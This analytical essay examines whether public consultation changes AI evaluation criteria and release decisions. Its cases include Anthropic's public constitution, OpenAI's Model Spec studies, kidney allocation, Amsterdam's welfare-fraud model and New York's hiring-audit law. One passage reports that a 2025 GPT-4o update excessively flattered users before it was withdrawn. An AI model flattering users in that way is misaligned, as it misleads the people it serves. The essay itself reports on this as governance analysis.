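Researchers who consult people about an AI system mostly ask them about details. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on projects that used participatory methods to design an AI system. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects, such as how the system explains its output. They influenced the model in only eight, for example by helping decide what it optimised or what confidence level it needed to flag a case. None of the projects let participants rule out using AI.

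Delgado and colleagues found the papers by searching a large archive of computing research and several leading AI conferences for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design". Two of them coded each paper on why the project involved people, what those people could influence, who took part and how. They placed each answer on a scale from consulting participants to letting them own the project, and settled disagreements by discussion. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

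The search would have missed work published outside computing or described in other terms. It also covered only AI projects, so it would rarely have found cases where a community talked a team out of using AI. The papers are more about design than evaluation, and none of the codes covers what happened when a product was ready for release. To find out whether public input affects releases, we have to follow individual cases further.

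### Four stages from comment to release

Suppose patients tell the company behind the hospital's chatbot that it should always name the warning symptoms. Their input has to survive four stages before it can affect what the company releases:

1. The company publishes the input, so outsiders can compare it with what happened next.
2. The input changes a criterion, such as a rule for judging the chatbot's answers.
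3. The company applies that criterion to a model it intends to release.
4. A bad result could delay, change or stop the release.

Input that doesn't pass the first stage can still have an effect, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. The fourth stage requires only that a result could have affected the release, because passing a test gives nobody a reason to hold a model back. Good evidence would be a rule, written beforehand, that ties the release to the result, or a case in which a bad result changed the company's plans.

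Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI developers on how far affected people can influence them, uses a similar test. It gives credit for public participation only if public documents show the full cycle of input, deliberation and a decision that the company carries out. A company can also earn credit by rejecting a proposal and giving its reasons. A rejected proposal has not changed a release, so this section counts it as reaching only the first stage, though the index's rule is a sensible way to measure whether a company listens.

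### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model picks the answers that best fit a written list of principles, the constitution, and training favours those answers. The principles therefore work as scoring criteria during training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults what the principles should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them.

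Researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped similar ones, and rewrote them as principles. Two people from each organisation led this step. About half of the ideas in the finished public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. It emphasised objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's did, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on a test that covers nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively where the other model refused to answer. So the public's criteria changed how a model behaved, with no obvious loss of ability.

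*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this result points towards a more democratic way to train AI, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Majorities sometimes vote for principles that mainly benefit a minority, as this one did when it supported a principle about accessibility for disabled people. But a principle about a need that few voters had come across would probably have failed.

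The public's model remained an experiment, but in its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The principle therefore passed the first three stages. We can be fairly confident that public input caused the change, because Anthropic named the source.

The principle's effect on Claude 3 is harder to determine. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. In its own experiments, models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do, which is a concern for a constitution that leans towards the second kind. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long essay on Claude's character and values, which makes it harder to trace what became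 of any one principle.

The principle does not seem to have passed the fourth stage. Anthropic's policy on release decisions dealt with catastrophic risks, and no published rule made the release of Claude 3 depend on how well it treated disabled users.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

In 2023, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of consulting the public about how AI should behave. It said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it published lessons from the projects and announced its own team to continue the work. The grants may have influenced OpenAI's criteria through that team, but a direct effect is hard to identify.

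OpenAI's later studies concerned its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and attributed some of the changes in that version of the spec to their early findings.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller study. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec, which the participants did not review, and compared the model's rankings with theirs.

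People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If this figure is the share of answer pairs that a person and the model ranked in the same order, someone who ranked the answers at random would agree about half the time. Four answers make six pairs, so a participant who agreed with the model on five of them would score 83%.

The figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might rank answers much as people do even where the Spec is vague. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and participants had to be able to read English. The disagreements are more informative, and they clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

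OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the rankings, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect hints of suicide, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read every response if there were many more participants.

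### What OpenAI adopted and refused

The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises three of the outcomes.

| What many participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content written for a broad audience | Adopted as a clarification | Consistent with the Spec's existing principles |
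| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work |

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the adopted change. It allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. It also extends the guidance on suicide to indirect hints and includes an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" as unscientific. These two additions match concerns from the study and may well have come from it, though OpenAI could have had other reasons for adding them.

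OpenAI distinguishes changes of principle from clarifications, where people's wishes fit the existing principles but the wording was ambiguous. It warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules, which developers and users cannot override. In the political case, participants got clearer wording but no change of principle.

There is a good argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a persuasive letter to one voter might object to a campaign that sends a different letter to each of ten million voters. OpenAI knew more about that risk than the participants did, but it could have explained it to them and asked again. It acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted the refusal.

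Relaxing the Spec alone would have had a limited effect because OpenAI has separate rules for customers. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* bans "individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution", even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. With a relaxed Spec, OpenAI's models could have written such messages, but campaigns that used them would still have broken the company's terms.

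### After the 2026 rewrite

A criterion that comes from the public can disappear when a company revises its rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also adjusted some default behaviours and retired much of the detailed style guidance.

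The sentence on political content for a broad audience probably remains in the updated Spec. This is an inference from its place in one of the Spec's highest-level rules rather than in the style guidance, and readers can check it against the published text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same hierarchy of instructions.

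Whether a rule survives also depends on how OpenAI classifies it. Mowshowitz objects that the company removed sections telling the model to "love humanity" and "be curious" as if they were matters of style. Patients who asked for a chatbot that sounds kind might consider that a basic requirement, while the company could classify it as style and later delete it. If the company recorded which rules came from public input, it would at least know whom to ask before deleting one.

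### Influence on behaviour and influence on release

The Model Spec affects how OpenAI's models behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for "training, evaluation, and governance". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow it. A rule that the public helped to write can therefore become a test for new models, which would take it through the third stage. The sentence on political content has probably got that far already in some form, at least in training.

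The fourth stage is more doubtful. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that "our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so it releases models that it knows fall short of the Spec in some respects. This is understandable, since no model is likely to follow such a long document perfectly, but it means that failing to follow a rule does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does tie releases to thresholds, but the public did not set them.

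In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, although the company's Model Spec already discouraged this. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its pre-deployment tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. After users complained, OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after releasing it.

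Here public complaints changed what OpenAI offered, but only after the release. The company then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when other measurements look good. Criteria in the Spec can therefore reach the fourth stage, although OpenAI's own staff decide whether a problem is serious enough to block a launch.

The table applies the four stages to the company cases.

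| Public input | Published? | Changed a criterion? | Used on a model headed for release? | Could have altered the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution as a whole | Yes | For a research model | No | No |
| Its principle on disability | Yes | Yes | Yes, in training | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants | Yes | Indirectly at most | Unclear | Not binding |
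| Broad political content (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | Yes, as a clarification | Probably | Possible, but no known case |
| Tailored political content and erotica (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | No | No | No |

For many people, influence on a model's behaviour may matter more than influence on its release. A blind user benefits if Claude describes pictures more helpfully, even if poor descriptions could not have delayed the model's release. Changing a model's behaviour also costs a company less than holding the model back, so the company can agree to it more often. But this doesn't help someone who thinks a product should not exist, or should not reach children until it is safer. None of the consultations above covered whether to release a model.

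### Where the input gets lost

Interviews with people who run consultations help explain these results. For *Going public* (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. They found that participation was expensive, was pursued by separate teams in isolation, and gave participants no power to decide. These interviews predate the Anthropic and OpenAI studies, so some of this may have changed. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the researchers behind the 80 papers they reviewed, three of them from industry.

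Much of the input arrives too late to affect the decision to release. Delgado and colleagues' interviewees reported that people could often discuss how an organisation would deploy AI, but not whether it would. OpenAI published its 2025 study after releasing GPT-5, and the revised Spec followed two months later. The study could improve later models, but it could not have affected GPT-5's release.

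The people who listen to participants often aren't the people who build the system. In several projects, user research specialists relayed participants' views to the engineers, and one interviewee on the technical side had little chance to talk to participants. These specialists can explain the technology and spot misunderstandings, but they also choose what to pass on. At OpenAI, researchers collected participants' views and wrote the proposals, which internal reviewers then weighed without the participants present.

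Teams also lose information when they convert people's opinions into data a computer can use. One interviewee, who was building a system to allocate resources, asked people to compare pairs of options. Some first thought about their own access to the resource, then wondered whether poverty should count too. By the end, many had changed their priorities. A model trained on their first answers would have kept applying views they had abandoned. A ranking of four chatbot answers has the same weakness, since it records a preference without the reasons that might later change it. OpenAI also collected written reasons, but it acknowledges that its methods do not yet capture how people's principles shift over time.

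Commercial priorities affect how much public input companies use. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described targets that came from the top of the organisation, and felt a need to "fight more with management" on behalf of the people consulted. Another admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. Someone Reuel and colleagues interviewed in 2025 described similar commercial pressure on which evaluations developers run. OpenAI said openly that it weighed its participants' preferences against product changes already under way and the practical limits of deployment. A company has to consider such things, but participants who see only the final decision cannot tell whether it was made for safety or convenience.

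It is easier to show from the public record that public input influenced a release than to show that it didn't, because a company might drop a feature after a bad session with users and never mention it. Groves and colleagues found that companies had no incentive to be transparent about their use of participation, so the published cases may not be typical. One of the documents that earns credit in Mushkani's index is a table that lists each public proposal, whether the organisation accepted it, and why. A company could add columns for the test that uses each accepted proposal and for what happens to a release if a model fails that test.

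## Has public input into evaluation changed what public bodies deploy?

Public bodies and charities use algorithms to allocate scarce goods and to select people for jobs or checks. The effect of public input is often easier to trace on these algorithms than on a company's AI models, because there is a single rule to track and a named official or board decides whether to use it. This section uses the same four stages as the company cases: publication, a changed criterion, use on a system meant for deployment, and the power to stop it.

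Most of these algorithms are much simpler than current AI models. The kidney rule described below is a priority formula, and the welfare model weighs 15 facts about each applicant. A patients' group can read such a formula to check whether it includes what they asked for, and analysts can run it on past cases to see who would have gained or lost. A chatbot that answers any question has no such formula. These examples can therefore show how institutions treat public input, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the public could write criteria for a general-purpose model in the same way.

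### Who gets a kidney

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and in a typical year only about a fifth of those in need get one, according to NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved*. A national transplant network, which a nonprofit organisation has run under a federal contract, decides the order in which patients are offered kidneys. Federal rules require the network to invite public comment on its policies and to review them periodically.

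Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how the US organ transplant network replaced its rule for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked on the new rule between 2004 and 2014, and it took effect on 4 December 2014. The old rule relied heavily on time on the waiting list. An early proposal would have given great weight to how many years of life a transplant was expected to add. It would have saved more years of life in total, but people objected at public hearings because it would have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. A later draft would have matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age, but federal officials warned that this could violate age discrimination law.

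The final rule was a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time matters most for the other kidneys, and the network now counts it from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor was slow to put the patient on the list.

Suppose a transplant would give a 30-year-old 10 extra years and a 60-year-old 4. A rule based only on years gained would always favour the younger patient. Under the compromise, the younger patient would probably come first for one of the best kidneys, but the older patient would come first for most other kidneys if they had waited longer.

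Analysts simulated the proposals and published estimates of how each would affect different groups of patients, so people could debate the estimates as well as the principle. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes an algorithm that has since cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. The algorithm's designers simulated 50,000 possible kidney policies, built a website where committee members could explore the results, and highlighted four that balance the objectives differently. The committee still has to decide how much weight to give each objective.

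Public input passed all four stages in this case. It changed the criterion, the network applied the new criterion to real patients, and objections stopped earlier versions. The network has also reopened the rule. In 2022 it barred hospitals from using formulas that made Black patients' kidneys appear to work better than those of other patients with the same test results. It later required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom those formulas had delayed.

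Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) calls public input and transparency key to the overhaul. They probably were, but it is hard to separate the effect of the patients' objections from that of the legal ones. A network free to ignore age discrimination law might have adopted a different rule after the same hearings. The process also took a decade, during which the network kept allocating kidneys under the old rule.

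### A food charity's rule

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food from donors and take it to organisations that need it. Somebody has to choose the recipient for each donation, and the neediest one may be a long drive away. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff spent a year designing a rule for this choice.

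Each participant built a small computer model of how they would rank the possible recipients. For every new donation, the system uses these models to cast the participants' votes, then combines the votes with the Borda rule, which gives each recipient points based on its place in each ranking.

| Voter's model | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Pantry | Shelter | Church |
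| Volunteer | Pantry | Shelter | Church |
| Recipient organisation | Shelter | Church | Pantry |
| Staff member | Shelter | Pantry | Church |

The shelter gets 6 points, the pantry 5 and the church 1. The shelter and the pantry each have two first places, but the shelter wins because nobody ranks it last. The system then shows its recommendation, with an explanation, to the staff member who makes the decision.

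When Lee and colleagues tested the rule on historical data, it distributed donations more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and considered the resulting algorithm fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. But the way the researchers asked people to build a model may have influenced the beliefs it recorded, so a different method might have produced a somewhat different rule.

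The participants had unusual control over the criteria because they defined the goals themselves. Their rule clearly passed the second stage. It is harder to say whether it passed the third, because the equity result comes from data on past donations and the charity kept the authority to decide whether to use the rule.

Later practice only hints that the study had an effect. Food Rescue Hero, a technology platform that grew out of 412 Food Rescue, suggests recipients to dispatchers based partly on how long each has gone without a donation. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that sites in the lowest quarter for donations have doubled their number of donations since the platform introduced these suggestions. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and doesn't mention the participants' rule. The charity may have learned from the study or reached a similar idea on its own.

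### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

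The city presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that using personal data this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables from the model but went ahead with the experiment.

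The city then had to decide what would count as a fair model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes error rates for the first version that show how much depended on that decision.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
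| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

City officials chose the first measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from each group, and most of the gap disappeared. But the gap on the third measure grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents. When groups differ in how often they need investigating, narrowing the gap on one of these measures tends to widen it on another, so somebody has to choose which measure matters most.

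In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The model also led to more investigations than before, with hardly any improvement in finding the right cases. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

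Outsiders cannot settle this conflict. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Chance may also explain part of the bias. For example, a 22% gap could easily be luck if the model wrongly flagged 50 of 800 men and 61 of 800 women, but it would be much harder to dismiss if the model wrongly flagged 150 of those men and 183 of those women.

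The project ended because the city could not show that the model did not discriminate, a point on which both accounts agree. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The Participation Council's influence on this outcome is hard to measure. Its advice changed which variables the model used, so that part of its input passed the third stage. The city refused its main demand, which was to stop the project. The project ended 20 months later because of a condition about discrimination, and the team already knew that it would lose the project if it could not correct the bias. The council had warned of this problem, and so had Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who recommended ending the project shortly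 before the alderman did. A national scandal may have mattered more than either. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021.

Amsterdam has since gone back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. The Participation Council no longer exists. The official public entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but doesn't explain why the city abandoned it. The entry still includes the city's hopeful claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and picks cases better than staff do.

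### A criterion written into law

New York City's Local Law 144 sets the criteria for bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Since 2023, employers that use these tools have had to get a yearly audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 30/40, or 0.75.

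The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) that advocates had asked why the law left out other protected characteristics, such as disability. They were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. This objection has some merit, since many applicants don't disclose a disability and a tool that disadvantages blind people may treat deaf people fairly. But an auditor could look for discrimination without relying on a single ratio, for example by asking disabled people to try the tool and report where it fails them.

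At the same workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued that evaluators should choose which risks to assess by their effect on vulnerable people and large groups, rather than by how easy they are to measure. New York's law put ease of measurement first in its treatment of disabled applicants, and OpenAI's framework similarly sets thresholds only for measurable dangers.

Few employers seem to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot see which tools it uses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one problem in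 a review of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Even full compliance would not take the criterion through the fourth stage, because the law requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The published ratio might help a rejected applicant sue under other anti-discrimination laws, but lawsuits are a slow and uncertain way to change a hiring tool.

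### What the cases share

| Case | Changed a criterion? | Used on a system meant for deployment? | Could a bad result stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 412 Food Rescue | Yes | Tested on past donations; later use unclear | The charity could decide |
| Smart Check: variables | Yes | Yes, in the pilot | Only as part of the bias test |
| Smart Check: demand to stop | No | No | The city stopped later, citing bias |
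| Local Law 144 | Set by legislators | Yes, if employers comply | Not under this law |

Kidney allocation is the clearest success. The transplant network had a legal duty to hear the public and formal authority over the rule, people could see simulations of what each proposal would do, and the network could reopen the rule when somebody found a fault in it. Amsterdam published test results and had an official who could stop the project, but the people affected could only advise. In New York, anyone who wants disability added to the audits has to persuade legislators to amend the law.

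It is plausible that these features mattered, but four cases cannot show that they did. Researchers also tend to write about unusual cases. Data & Society notes that there are few real stories of public deliberation over a morally important algorithm, so Robinson's case may be famous because it is unusual. Protest can also change what a public body deploys, even when the protesters have no formal role. Lee and colleagues describe software for scheduling school start times in Boston that aimed to reduce racial disparities. Its developers had not considered other things families cared about, and the city abandoned it after a public backlash. To find out which features matter, researchers would have to follow many consultations from the start, including those that achieve nothing.

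### Would a legal duty to evaluate help?

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that American public bodies already have most of the legal tools they need. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to set goals and measure results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their important programmes, and purchasing rules let them test what they buy. Ho and colleagues want agencies to presume that any high-impact AI system is important enough to need such a study. They also want contracts that forbid testing to be unenforceable where a system affects people's rights or safety. They describe a law school that nearly signed a licence banning any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying.

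A Colorado trial shows one reason to keep evaluating a tool after buying it. The state's labour department tried a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked it, and results looked better than in the past. But the tool did not save time compared with a control group that worked without it, though it may have made different reviewers' work more consistent. Without the control group, the department might have credited the tool with an improvement that had some other cause.

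Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the existing duties have achieved little. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that affect people's rights in 2024, and its evaluation plan for 2025 covered none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. Under the 1993 law, some agencies learned to set targets they could easily meet.

Customs and Border Protection reported that its system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo beat its target on every measure, including the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers stopped from boarding. The agency had no measure of how often the system was wrong. Travellers wrongly kept off a plane would probably have suggested one, so a duty to evaluate would be more useful if affected people could help choose the measures.

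The White House budget office has issued more specific rules for AI, including testing before use and monitoring afterwards, but a new administration can rewrite them. The General Services Administration's Office of Evaluation Sciences, which completed more than 120 studies across government after 2015, no longer exists. A statute would be harder to undo, but it would also need funding.

Ho and colleagues argue that clear goals help buyers find products that work, in reply to the objection that evaluation slows innovation. That seems right for a large agency, but a small town could spend more on a trial than on the software. They suggest measuring every system routinely and running randomised trials on those with the highest stakes, which helps. Poor evaluation can also be worse than none. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026), an account of a meeting of officials in Geneva, warns that an evaluator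 who just repeats a vendor's claims makes officials more confident without giving them a reason to be.

### Asking what matters before testing

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that, before anyone chooses a test, the organisation should ask decision-makers, staff and people the system may affect what matters to them. It would then turn their answers into things an evaluator can observe, and record what is still uncertain and which decisions the evidence must inform, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot.

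Their example is an invented rail company that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether it shifts blame to frontline workers. A benchmark for language models would not measure either effect, but an evaluator could time the work or check who is blamed for a bad shortlist.

In Amsterdam, this step could have brought the Participation Council in two years earlier. One member recalled wanting to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?", a good question to ask before building a system. But the method has weaknesses. In the rail example, a worry about who benefits and who bears new risks becomes "fairness and equity", a label broad enough to cover all three measures that conflicted in Amsterdam. Holmes and colleagues also suggest that a language model could stand in for people when there is little opportunity to consult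 them. A hurried organisation might take that option first and get a model's predictions of what welfare applicants want instead of the applicants' own views. The organisation also has no obligation to act on the answers it gets.

### Building a field test around the decision

Schwartz also proposed, with Waters, a forum called FRAME for testing AI with real users on a large scale (*Real-World AI Evaluation*, 2026). Large panels of people would use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and report how they used, adapted or abandoned them. A second part of the project would turn these reports into measures that organisations can compare. Sharing the work would save each organisation from paying for its own tests. However, a panel member pretending to apply for welfare doesn't risk losing money they need for rent, so a city would still need a trial with its own applicants.

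Amsterdam's pilot came close to a good trial of this kind. The city tested real applications, looked for bias and poor performance, and acted on what it found. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly. The city could have randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then had investigators check a sample from each half without knowing which ones the model or the caseworkers had flagged.

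The city and the Participation Council could also have agreed beforehand on which results would end the project. They might have chosen to stop if the model wrongly flagged more people than caseworkers did, or if the gap between any two groups was larger than under the old system. Council members would then have known what their advice could achieve. They could still have objected to profiling applicants at all, and a trial would not have answered that objection.

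A trial like this would also test the caseworkers. Ho and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation compares an AI system with existing practice rather than with perfection, and existing practice in Amsterdam was biased too. If the city had a duty to evaluate how it screened welfare applicants, whether caseworkers or a model did the screening, that duty would have continued after the city switched off the model.
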